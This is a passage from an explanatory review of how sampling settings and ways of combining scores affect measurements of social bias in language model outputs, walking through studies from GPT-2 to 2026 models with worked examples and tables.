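Stepanova and colleagues did not sample completions, so applying their result to generated text is an inference. This inference is plausible because sampling draws on the same word probabilities. But a model may write neither of the sentences being compared, and Stepanova and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that probabilities don't always match what a model writes.

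If the inference holds, both earlier studies have a gap. IndiCASA fixes the attribute and lets the model choose the group. A model that writes "Brahmin" in every blank would look stereotyped on "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion", even if it also wrote "Brahmin" in the sentence about the tiny hut. The result is hard to interpret unless the test includes both sentences. The Nepali prompts usually name the stereotyped group, so they don't show whether the model would write the same thing about another group.

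A fuller test would give the model two prompts and count two kinds of completion for each. The numbers here are invented:

| Completions out of 100 | "Boys are" | "Girls are" |
|---|---|---|
| Good at math | 12 | 15 |
| Bad at math | 3 | 9 |
| Anything else | 85 | 76 |

The ratio of "good" to "bad" is higher for boys (4 to 1) than for girls (5 to 3), even though the model seems to favor girls if we count only the first row. The signed score for sentence probabilities is a difference between the logarithms of two such ratios, so the same formula works for counts and gives ln(4) − ln(5/3) ≈ 0.88, a lean towards the stereotype. A report should also include the last row, because the ratio ignores it and here it contains most of the completions.

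Similarity scores could use the same four sentences as references. An evaluator would add a completion's similarities to "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are bad at math", then subtract its similarities to the other two. With plain word counts, the result is zero for every completion, because the two pairs of references contain the same words. These references only work with a method that captures which attribute is paired with which group.

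## Other sweeps of generation settings, from GPT-2 to models of 2026

In Pandey and Chhetri's sweep, the biased completion rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Other researchers have varied the generation settings and found anything from almost no change to a doubling. In some cases, changing the setting reversed which group came out worse.

### Toxicity and length in GPT-2

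The early experiments used models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It continued the text it was given and had no training to follow instructions or avoid giving offence. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) sampled 20 completions per prompt and scored them with automatic classifiers. One classifier rated toxicity, roughly how abusive or offensive a text is, from 0 to 1. The researchers divided the average toxicity score for prompts about women by the average for prompts about men, so a ratio above 1 means the completions about women were more toxic on average.

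The ratio depended on how many tokens GPT-2 wrote and on which prompts it received:

| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Short templates, such as "The woman is the most" | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With the Wikipedia openings, ten-token completions show almost no difference in toxicity between women and men, but 50-token completions show 43% more toxicity for women. With the templates, the ratio has no clear trend as the completions get longer. The scoring method may explain part of this. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and the completion together because the classifiers handle sentence fragments poorly. After ten new tokens, much of the scored text is still the human-written opening, which would hide differences between the completions. The templates are shorter, so they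 would hide less.

Changing the temperature could reverse the result. At ten tokens, texts about men were more toxic at T = 0.6, while texts about women were more toxic at T = 1.0. If the ratio at T = 1.0 was the 1.07 in the table, a small change was enough to bring it below 1. The ratios were much higher at T = 0, but they were calculated from a single completion per prompt.

By contrast, the ratio of average sentiment in the same completions hardly changed as the texts grew longer, and at almost any length it suggested little difference between women and men. The direction of the difference depended on the sentiment analyser. One gave a ratio of 1.03, slightly more positive for women, and another gave 0.94.

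Ratios of averages also exaggerate small differences between low scores. In texts about religions, average toxicity for Sikhism was 18 times that for Hinduism at ten tokens and 3.8 times at 40. Hypothetical averages of 0.018 and 0.001 at ten tokens, and 0.019 and 0.005 at 40, would give these ratios, but the difference between the averages would shrink only from 0.017 to 0.014.

A high toxicity score doesn't always mean that a text demeans the group in the prompt. In one completion that scored 0.98, a bride is raped. The violence raises the score, which then counts towards toxicity "about women".

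### Counting negative texts about each group

Dhamala and colleagues counted texts instead of averaging scores. They generated 100 texts per prompt with GPT-2 and with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model based on GPT-3's design, and cut each text to one sentence. They varied temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, top-p from 0.1 to 0.9 and top-k from 10 to 2,000.

They measured the share of texts with negative sentiment (a score of −0.25 or lower) and the share with negative regard, which is the attitude a text conveys towards the group it mentions. "The woman was the happiest thief in town" contains a cheerful word but conveys low regard for the woman. A classifier trained on human ratings assigned the regard labels.

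Changing top-k alone could double the share of GPT-2 texts with negative regard:

| Group in the prompt | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 16.5% | 36.8% |
| Christian | 17.4% | 36.3% |
| Straight | 17.6% | 31.8% |

Both kinds of negative text became more common as the output became more varied. Dhamala and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of three-word sequences, which is high when a model rarely repeats phrases. The correlation between variety and the share of negative texts was above 0.83 with short templates and above 0.90 with Wikipedia openings.

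Word choice explains at least part of the increase. As top-p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in texts about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in texts about atheists. Few of the most likely words about Christians were negative, so allowing less likely words changed those texts more.

More varied text is often lower in quality, and the classifiers were trained on well-formed English, so Dhamala and colleagues asked people to label 164 low-quality texts. The human labels correlated with the classifiers' at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. They also randomly swapped words in 1,489 good sentences. Even at the highest swap rate they tried, 50%, the share classified as having negative regard fell only from 23.9% to 21.7%. The regard classifier thus depends mainly on which words occur, much as TF-IDF does, and would probably struggle to tell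 who did what to whom.

The settings also changed which group fared better. With GPT-2, texts about Christians had less negative sentiment than texts about Muslims up to a top-p of about 0.65, and more above it. With GPT-Neo, the order of Black and white people reversed at a top-k of about 250. Near such a crossing point the two rates are nearly equal, so their order can be due to chance. A reversal is stronger evidence of a real change when the two rates differ clearly on both sides of the crossing point.

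Few readers of bias studies could have checked for this. Dhamala and colleagues listed the generation settings used in ten earlier fairness papers and found that three did not report any.

### A gap that shrinks while both rates rise

Even when the order of two groups stays the same, the summary can determine whether a change looks good or bad. Dhamala and colleagues give the share of GPT-2 texts with negative regard for women and men as temperature rises. The last three rows follow from the first two:

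| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| Men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Gap | 11.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Men's rate divided by women's | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| Average of the two rates | 21.1% | 30.5% |

The higher temperature is fairer when measured by the gap or the ratio, but worse when measured by the average, because both groups receive more negative text. The gap narrows because the rate for women, which started lower, rises by 12.5 points, while the rate for men rises by 6.3.

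The same thing happened to religious groups when Dhamala and colleagues raised top-p in GPT-Neo. The share of texts with negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists. The gap between the two groups fell from 23.4 points to 10.6 because negative regard rose more for Christians.

A developer who chose the temperature that minimized the gap between women and men would nearly double the negative texts about women. The two rates measure how often a model writes something negative about each group, and the gap between them shows whether it treats the groups alike. Readers can calculate the gap, the ratio and the average from published rates, but they cannot recover the rates from the gap alone.

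The similarity margin has the same weakness, because it is also a difference. Suppose the average similarity to the stereotypical reference rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and the similarity to the anti-stereotypical one rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The margin falls from 0.20 to 0.05, which looks like less bias, even though the completions have moved closer to the stereotype. Reporting both similarities makes this visible.

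### An experiment with the opposite result

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, found that higher temperature usually produced fewer negative completions. They tested six models, including GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three sizes of GPT-3, on prompts about Black and white people. Each group had ten prompts of each type, and each prompt received 150 completions of 50 tokens at every setting. They counted the completions that a classifier labelled toxic and those with strongly negative sentiment.

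They summarized each sweep with a rank correlation, which is −1 if the rate falls at every step and 1 if it rises at every step. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, which Dhamala and colleagues also used, temperature had a correlation of −0.92 with toxicity and −0.71 with negative sentiment on one set of prompts about Black people, with top-p at 0.9. Changing top-k had no consistent effect, whereas Dhamala and colleagues had found large changes.

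A rank correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. A rate that falls steadily from 60% to 59% gets the same −1 as one that falls steadily from 60% to 10%. Not every model followed the pattern, either. On the same prompts, toxicity rose with temperature for GPT-2 at a top-p of 0.3 (correlation 0.83) and for one GPT-3 model at a top-p of 0.9 (correlation 0.87). Das and Balke dismissed such cases as artefacts of random sampling because they were rare, although these two each had a p-value of 0.01.

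The two teams used similar templates, so the prompts alone probably don't explain why they disagree. Their completions differed in length, and they used different classifiers and cut-offs. The starting rates could matter too. Das and Balke argue that a higher temperature brings in neutral words that displace offensive ones. That works if the most likely text is offensive, but the same change will bring in offensive words if that text is bland.

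A simple model covers both cases. Suppose that raising the temperature replaces a share q of the texts with less predictable ones, of which a share m are negative whichever group the prompt names. Then

new rate = (1 − q) × old rate + q × m.

The gender figures above fit this formula with q = 0.56 and m = 38%. A formula with two unknowns can nearly always be made to fit two groups, so this is no evidence that the model is right. But it shows how one mechanism could produce opposite results. Women at 15.6% and men at 26.6% both move up towards 38%, while a group that started at 60% would fall to about 47%. The gap between any two groups would shrink.

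### Newer models and forced choices

Models from the past two years have had extensive training to follow instructions, and temperature often affects their results much less. In *Contextual StereoSet* (January 2026), Basu and Chakraborty tested six of these models at three temperatures. They took 50 items from the American StereoSet dataset, each with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option, and placed every item in 360 contexts combining 12 countries, five dates from 1990 to 2030, three styles of speech and two kinds of listener. Each model therefore answered 18,000 questions at each temperature.

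The models didn't write free completions. They answered 1, 2 or 3 to show which option "most people would consider typical". Basu and Chakraborty accept that this may measure knowledge of stereotypes more than a tendency to use them. The rate is the share of answers that picked the stereotypical option:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.670 | 0.107 |
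| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.031 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.001 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.001 |

Between T = 0 and T = 1, the rate changed by less than half a point for four of the six models. Grok's rate fell by almost 11 points, taking it from second-highest to lowest, so a ranking of these models by bias depends on the temperature used.

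A rate can stay this stable if a model is confident in its answers. With two options whose raw scores differ by 5, the less likely one has a probability of 0.7% at T = 1. If the scores differ by 1, its probability rises from 19% at T = 0.7 to 27% at T = 1. Grok may have had many such close decisions. A rate can also stay stable if changes in opposite directions on different questions cancel out.

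The stereotypical rate can fall without a weaker leaning towards stereotypes. As temperature rises, the answers move towards an even split among the three options, which would give a rate of one third. We can't tell from the rate alone whether Grok gave more anti-stereotypical answers or more unrelated ones.

For generalizing to other stereotypes, the effective sample is also smaller than 18,000, because there are only 50 items. An evaluator could subtract each item's stereotypical rate at T = 1 from its rate at T = 0. Grok's average difference of 10.7 points would be less than two standard errors only if the 50 differences had a standard deviation above 38 points, which is unlikely. For DeepSeek's average of 3.1 points, a standard deviation above 11 points would be enough. DeepSeek's fall is therefore much less certain than Grok's to hold for other stereotypes.

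For most of these models, context affected the stereotypical rate more than temperature did. Setting the question in 1990 instead of 2030 raised Claude Haiku's rate by 5.1 points, while varying the temperature changed it by 0.1 points. Describing DeepSeek's listener as someone unlike it instead of someone like it raised DeepSeek's rate by 13.3 points.

Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests models as characters in video games, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved a fairness score for DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most about 5%. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the share of biased programs from Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.51 at T = 0 to 0.43 at T = 1. Its code quality also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65, so some programs may have stopped counting as biased only because they were worse. The share for Qwen3-8B, which reasons before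 it answers, stayed nearly constant.

### A verdict near a cut-off

Small changes matter most when an evaluator turns a rate into a pass-or-fail result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Position*, a position paper published in August. They asked the model to write about Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women in four occupations. The prompts came in four types, each with five wordings, and the model wrote five texts per prompt at each of two settings, for a total of 3,200 texts.

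They counted a text as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve keywords, such as "submissive", "radical", "traditional" or "quiet". The low-randomness setting was T = 0.2 with top-p at 0.9, and the high-randomness setting was T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Both controls changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. Each rate comes from 400 texts:

| Group | Low randomness | High randomness | Change in points |
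|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 7.5% | 8.5% | +1.0 |
| Muslim men | 10.5% | 10.3% | −0.2 |
| Christian women | 5.5% | 7.8% | +2.3 |
| Muslim women | 4.3% | 6.3% | +2.0 |

An audit that flagged any group above 5% would pass the texts about Muslim women at the first setting and flag them at the second. The counts are 17 and 25, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors if the texts are independent, so chance could easily produce these opposite verdicts.

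The group totals also hide larger changes. Vladimirova and colleagues give the rates for every combination of group, prompt type and setting. Adding up the four groups gives the number of texts with a keyword, again out of 400:

| Prompt type | Low randomness | High randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of a job applicant | 11 | 12 |
| Story | 57 | 95 |
| Report of a workplace incident | 31 | 18 |
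| Hiring memo | 12 | 6 |

In stories, the rate rose from 14% to 24%, and it rose for all four groups. This rise is about 3.4 standard errors if the texts are independent, but they aren't entirely, because five texts share each prompt. In workplace reports and hiring memos, the rate fell. For Muslim men, the rise in stories (from 17 texts to 29) nearly cancelled out the falls in reports (from 18 to 8) and memos (from 7 to 1), so averaging over prompt types would make the setting appear to have no effect on texts about them.

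Counting keywords makes the story result hard to interpret. A story about a nurse on a "quiet" ward counts as stereotyped, and stories had more room for such words, at about 130 words each compared with 100 to 113 for the other types. Higher randomness may have made the stories more colourful without making them more prejudiced.

Vladimirova and colleagues also tested the effect of random sampling alone by repeating a smaller set of prompts with five random seeds, the numbers that start the sampling. The highest group rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Under the design they describe, each seed gives 32 texts per group, so this range is the difference between three texts and four.

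A second experiment in the paper has an equally small margin. Vladimirova and colleagues told a Mistral model that Philippe and Elena were a manager and an assistant, added an irrelevant detail about each, and asked which was which. Here are the answers out of 50 in one version of the prompt:

| Answer | Low randomness | High randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Elena is the manager | 25 | 13 |
| Philippe is the manager | 13 | 14 |
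| Ambiguous | 12 | 23 |

They describe this as a reversal, but Philippe leads by only one answer at the second setting. The clearer change is that the model gave fewer definite answers. Elena's share fell by 24 points, or about 2.5 standard errors if the answers are independent, and nearly all of those answers became ambiguous. A score that left out ambiguous answers would not show this change.

### Settings beyond temperature

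A sweep of temperature and top-p can also miss settings that matter more. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion language models in October. These models start with a row of blanks, here 256 tokens long, and fill it in over many steps, often several tokens at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The user can choose how many tokens to fill per step, which blanks to fill first, and how large a block of text to work on at once.

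Saito and colleagues kept temperature fixed and ran 10,000 questions under 24 combinations of these controls. Half the questions describe two people without enough information to decide between them, so the right answer is "neither". The bias score for these questions is the number of stereotypical answers minus the number of anti-stereotypical ones, divided by the number of valid answers. Across the combinations, the score varied by more than 40% for every model, and the three models' ranking changed. One of the settings involved no randomness for two of the models, so the differences can't all come from chance in sampling.

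Some of the variation may come from excluded answers. The score includes only responses in the required format, and the models failed to follow that format more often as they filled in more tokens per step. For this reason, Saito and colleagues consider the scores for one model, Dream-7B, less reliable at the fastest settings.

Training the models to be less biased lowered the average score, but scores still depended on the settings. After one kind of training, LLaDA ranked anywhere from first to third of the three models, depending on the combination of settings.

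### What these experiments counted or averaged

Most of the sweeps reduce each text to a label and count the labels, as the biased completion rate does:

| Experiment | Text or answer | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Free completions | Ratio of average scores |
| Dhamala and colleagues | Free completions | Share with negative regard or sentiment |
| Das and Balke | Free completions | Share with toxicity or negative sentiment |
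| Basu and Chakraborty | Choice of three options | Share of stereotypical choices |
| Vladimirova and colleagues | Free text | Share with a keyword |
| Saito and colleagues | Reasoning, then a choice | Difference between two counts |

None of these sweeps measured how similar the texts were to a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical reference. They show that a count can depend on the settings, sometimes heavily, but they don't show whether this similarity would have changed in the same way.

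The nearest evidence comes from a different comparison by Akyürek and colleagues. They ranked the 20 completions of each prompt by toxicity and compared groups using only the most toxic one, then the two most toxic, and so on up to all 20. Texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans scored 1.32 times as high as texts about European Americans when only the most toxic completion was used, and 1.05 times as high when the ten most toxic were used.

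The completions and the classifier were the same in both cases. The groups differed mainly in their worst texts, and averaging in milder ones hid most of the difference. A count of texts above a high threshold also includes only the extreme ones, so it could show a difference between groups that nearly disappears in the mean. The effect was smaller for women and men, with a ratio of 1.14 for the most toxic completion and 1.03 for the top five.

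## Proposals for reporting the measures together or as one score

Pandey and Chhetri recommend using a count and a similarity score together, and they report the two separately. Other researchers have published ways to present several measures side by side or merge them into one number. These methods weren't designed for a biased completion rate and similarity to reference texts, so applying them here is an extension. The proposals below combine results for a whole model, while the Nepali labelling rule and IndiCASA's nearer-reference rule combine two similarities to label a single completion.

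### Separate numbers side by side

The closest parallel comes from research on toxic language. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave GPT-2 and four other models 100,000 sentence openings from the web. They sampled 25 continuations of each and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They report two numbers:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
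- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both numbers come from the same list of highest scores. One is the mean of the list, and the other is the share of scores at or above a threshold. They are therefore related like the area under an exceedance curve and the curve's height at one point.

They can also rank two methods differently. Gehman and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic with a blocklist, which bans certain words, and with a vocabulary shift, which makes words associated with non-toxic text more likely. These are the results for prompts that were themselves toxic:

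| Version of GPT-2 | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Blocklist | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The blocklist does better on the first measure and the vocabulary shift does better on the second. The difference on the second measure is tiny and could have been close to zero before rounding, so the example shows how the measures could disagree but is weak evidence that they do. Readers can still judge this for themselves because they can see both numbers.

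Both measures rise with the number of continuations. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, this would imply a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation, and 100 continuations would raise the probability to about 0.93. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses ten completions per prompt and adds a third measure, the average toxicity of all completions, which doesn't rise just because the evaluator samples more.

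An evaluator of stereotypes could report the same three numbers: the highest similarity to the stereotypical reference among each prompt's completions, averaged over prompts; the share of prompts with at least one completion whose similarity exceeds τ; and the mean similarity of all completions. This would require several completions per prompt.

Some software already prints a count and a similarity separately. *LangFair* (2025), a Python package, has one set of functions for stereotypes and another for comparing responses to paired prompts. The sample output in *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), which presents the framework behind the package, includes a "stereotype fraction" of 0.08 and a cosine similarity of 0.83, both made up for illustration. This similarity is between a model's responses to two prompts that differ only in the group they name, not between a response and a reference text,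 so a high value suggests equal treatment. A high similarity to a stereotypical reference suggests the opposite, so anyone who put both similarities in one table would have to state which direction is better for each.

Akyürek and colleagues propose a larger table. Each row is a combination of prompt set and generation settings, and each column is a scoring tool, with one column for human ratings of a subsample. Researchers add rows for new prompt sets and columns for new measures. Anyone testing a method for reducing bias fills in the table before and after applying it.

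They filled in an example for GPT-3 with five completions per prompt. Each entry is a ratio of average scores, as in their comparisons of women and men. Here are the rows for T = 1.0:

| Prompts and new tokens | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective API | Sentiment, VADER | Sentiment, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia openings, 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia openings, 30 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
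| Short templates, 10 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Short templates, 30 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

In the first row, one classifier scores the texts about women as 83% more toxic than those about men, and the other scores them as 15% less toxic. The average of the two ratios, 1.34, matches neither result and hides the disagreement. The two classifiers agree on the short templates, so an evaluator who used only templates would not discover that they can disagree.

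The table doesn't show which classifier is right about the Wikipedia openings. Human ratings could, but that column is empty in the example. Each added setting also multiplies the number of rows, and Akyürek and colleagues advise researchers to pick a representative subset. Researchers who choose the subset after seeing the results could pick rows that support a particular conclusion.

For the Nepali sweep, this format would have one row per temperature, with columns for the biased completion rate, the two mean similarities and the average completion length. A complete table would have made the conflict between the rates and the averages much easier to notice.

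### Multiplying two scores

The best-known combined score for stereotypes is ICAT, the Idealized Context Association Test score, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, introduced with their dataset. For each item, the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated options. The model writes nothing. ICAT combines two percentages:

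- The language modeling score, lms, is how often the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score, ss, is how often it gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50.

The formula is

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50.

Nadeem and colleagues wanted a perfect model to score 100, a model that always prefers stereotypes (or always their opposites) to score 0, and a model that guesses at random to score 50. The formula meets all three conditions, but very different models can get the same score:

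| lms | ss | icat | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 80 | Leans towards stereotypes |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | Leans away from stereotypes |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | Often prefers the unrelated option |

A random guesser gets an ICAT of 50, and so does a fluent model that prefers the stereotype three times in four (lms 100, ss 75). A developer would need a different remedy for each model, and the score alone doesn't show which one is needed. Starting from a perfect model, ICAT falls by two points for each point that ss moves away from 50, and by one point for each point of lms lost. This weighting follows from the three conditions and the choice of a simple product, and nothing about stereotypes requires it.

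Later papers define the parts differently. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, count an item towards lms if either meaningful option is more probable than the unrelated one. They repeat that a random guesser has an lms of 50, but under their definition both its lms and its ICAT would be 66.7, because the unrelated option comes first in only a third of random orderings.

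*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) defines its bias score as 1 minus the product of lms and a fairness term, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. This score also rises when a model is incoherent. A model that picks one of the three options at random has no lean towards stereotypes, but its score is 1 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.33.

Experiments by Chand and colleagues show both the use and the limits of a combined score, ICAT. The team applied four methods of reducing bias to ten models, each time targeting one of four categories (gender, profession, race or religion), and then measured all four, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 evaluations. ICAT for the targeted category improved significantly in 33 of the 160 experiments (20.6%). For the other categories, it got significantly worse in 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%).

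A single score can be used to summarize 640 results this way, and it shows a failure that ss alone would hide. When comparing the methods, Chand and colleagues count any fall in ss as a success. If ss fell from 52 to 40 with lms at 100, they would count this as a success even though the model had moved further from 50, whereas ICAT would fall from 96 to 80.

But a change in ICAT doesn't show whether the model's language ability or its bias changed. When the researchers targeted profession, the average ICAT for profession fell by 3.16 points. They attribute the fall to damage to the models' language ability, but a stronger preference for either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped completions would also lower the score. To explain particular results, they look at lms and ss separately. One of the three largest drops in stereotype score outside the targeted category came with a fall of more than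 20% in lms, so that model had also lost much of its ability to recognize a sensible sentence.

A product of a biased completion rate and a mean similarity would have the same defect, without ICAT's rationale. ICAT combines fluency and lack of bias, which are separate qualities that a model should have at once. The rate and the similarity are both meant to measure the same quality, so multiplying them mostly counts it twice.

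### Weights and compensation

The simplest alternative is a weighted sum. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) uses one to choose among candidate words while a model is writing:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency,

where both parts run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and the user sets α between 0 and 1. The weight is at least visible, and a reader who disagrees with it can recalculate. With α = 0.5, however, a perfectly fair word that makes no sense scores 0.5, because one part compensates for the other.

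*HoloFair* (2026), which concerns image generators, uses a geometric mean to avoid this. It joins the diversity of the people in a model's images under ordinary prompts with their diversity under prompts that tend to trigger bias. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product:

| Two scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 and 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
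| 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A high score on one measure can no longer offset a zero on the other, but it can still offset a milder fault, as the first two rows show. An evaluator would have to report the lower score, or both scores, to prevent this entirely.

Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *LIBRA*, combine a product with a weighted sum. They tested models on about 168,000 sentences from New Zealand media, many of which contain Māori words. A model that doesn't know that "karani" means grandmother can't be tested for stereotypes about grandmothers with that word, so their score, EiCAT, takes knowledge of local words into account. It joins three measures, each from 0 to 1:

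- lms, which again measures how well the model avoids the unrelated option
- JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of the model's scores for stereotyped sentences with that for anti-stereotyped ones and is 0 if the two are identical
- bbs, the share of local words that the model defines correctly.

The formula is

EiCAT = lms × [α × (1 − JSD) + (1 − α) × bbs].

Pang and colleagues don't choose a fixed weight. They set α equal to bbs, so that the bias term counts for more when a model knows more of the words. Substituting bbs for α gives

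EiCAT = lms × bbs × (2 − JSD − bbs),

which reproduces their published scores. For Llama-3-8B, 0.775 × 0.073 × (2 − 0.034 − 0.073) ≈ 0.107, and they report 10.72 on a scale of 100.

In this form, the effects of the weight are easier to see. Here are four invented models with a perfect lms:

| JSD (bias) | bbs (local words known) | EiCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
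| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An unbiased model that has learned no local words and a fully biased model that has learned all of them both score zero. The fully biased model would score higher if it had learned only half of the words. In general, learning more local words lowers a model's score once bbs exceeds 1 − JSD/2.

In practice, every model recognized few of the words, and bbs largely determined the results. Pang and colleagues warn against comparing JSD between the models they tested that fill in blanks and those that write from left to right. Within each type, ranking the models by EiCAT gives the same order as ranking them by bbs. Of the eight blank-filling models, BERT-large has the highest JSD, meaning the most bias, but also the highest EiCAT. Removing all its measured bias would raise its EiCAT only from 5.9 to 7.8 out of 100.

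Two smaller tests are even more fragile. For text from young New Zealanders, the bbs values are 0, 4.76% and 9.52%, which fit 0, 1 and 2 words out of 21. RoBERTa-large scores 14.4 on this test and ALBERT-xxlarge scores 7.5, so one correctly defined word may account for most of the gap.

Pang and colleagues were right to separate lack of knowledge from lack of bias. Reporting bbs next to JSD would have done this without letting one measure substitute for the other. A similar distinction may matter in the Nepali study, since a model that lacks information about the Bahuns could write something neutral for that reason alone.

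### Averages and the problem of scale

Averaging has another difficulty when the measures come in different units. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, proposed UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity and bias together. To compare it with other methods, they measured the gaps between texts about different groups and summarized three gaps with a quadratic mean:

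Q = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3).

Squaring gives the largest gap extra influence. Gaps of 3, 3 and 3 have a Q of 3, and so do gaps of 0, 0 and 5.2, although the second set's ordinary average is only 1.7. Squaring makes sense if one severe gap is worse than several mild ones and all three gaps are on the same scale.

In one of the paper's experiments, they are not. Its Q joins the gaps between women and men in perplexity (how unpredictable the text is), in regard and in toxicity. These are the figures for four of the ten systems:

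| System | Perplexity gap | Regard gap | Toxicity gap | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDDIA, full version | 3.10 | 0.24 | 15.4 | 9.07 |
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 5.50 | 0.81 | 20.6 | 12.32 |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 2.84 | 1.14 | 24.6 | 14.31 |
| Trigger | 5.29 | 0.25 | 24.6 | 14.53 |

For GPT-2, the toxicity gap makes up 93% of the sum of squares and the regard gap 0.1%. Eliminating the regard gap would lower Q from 12.32 to 12.31. Q ranks the ten systems in the same order as the toxicity gap alone, except that it separates the two systems whose toxicity gaps tie at 24.6. The toxicity-only version of UDDIA has the largest regard gap of the ten but still ranks fourth.

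Yang and colleagues print the separate gaps beside each Q, so readers can see this for themselves. They can also check the arithmetic, which would be impossible with Q alone. In another table, Trigger has gaps of 3.01, 2.71 and 0.94, which give a Q of 2.40, but the table lists 2.24. The corrected value would move Trigger from third to last among the four debiasing methods.

The Nepali figures would raise the same problem. Across the temperatures Pandey and Chhetri quote, the biased completion rate spans 0.015 (from 0.740 to 0.755) and the mean similarity spans 0.0041 (from 0.2184 to 0.2225). They do not propose a combined score, but suppose an evaluator averaged the two measures with equal weights. Over these ranges, the rate would change the average about 3.7 times as much as the similarity would, despite the equal weights.

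A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Only two temperatures have both figures:

| | T = 0 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased completion rate | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| Mean similarity | 0.2213 | 0.2184 |
| Average of the raw values | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.52 | 0 |

The rescaled score falls by half its scale when the rate changes by half a percentage point and the similarity by 0.003. At T = 1.0, the study labelled 74% of the completions as stereotypical, but the rescaled score is zero, which readers could mistake for an absence of bias. Rescaling also magnifies noise. It stretches a 1.5-point range in the rate to fill the whole scale, and the rate's estimated standard error is about 0.8 points, more than half of that range.

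*HALF* (2025) combines three measures of gender bias in summaries into one score: differences in gendered words, in how often the right name appears, and in invented names. For each measure, it subtracts the average over all the models tested, divides by the standard deviation, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. It then averages the three results, so no measure has extra influence because of its units. But a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Adding one very biased model makes all the others look better, although their summaries haven't changed. If all the models are nearly alike, dividing by a tiny standard deviation exaggerates the small differences between them.

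Fixed reference points would avoid both problems. An evaluator could set zero at the similarity score of neutral completions and one at the score of completions that people judge clearly stereotypical. Those points would stay the same for every model and temperature, but someone would have to collect the human judgments first.

### Human ratings as a check

Combining two automatic measures can't correct an error they share. Pandey and Chhetri calculated both the rate and the mean similarity from the wording of the same completions, so a completion that negates the stereotype in nearly the same words may raise both, though people who read the text can catch the error.

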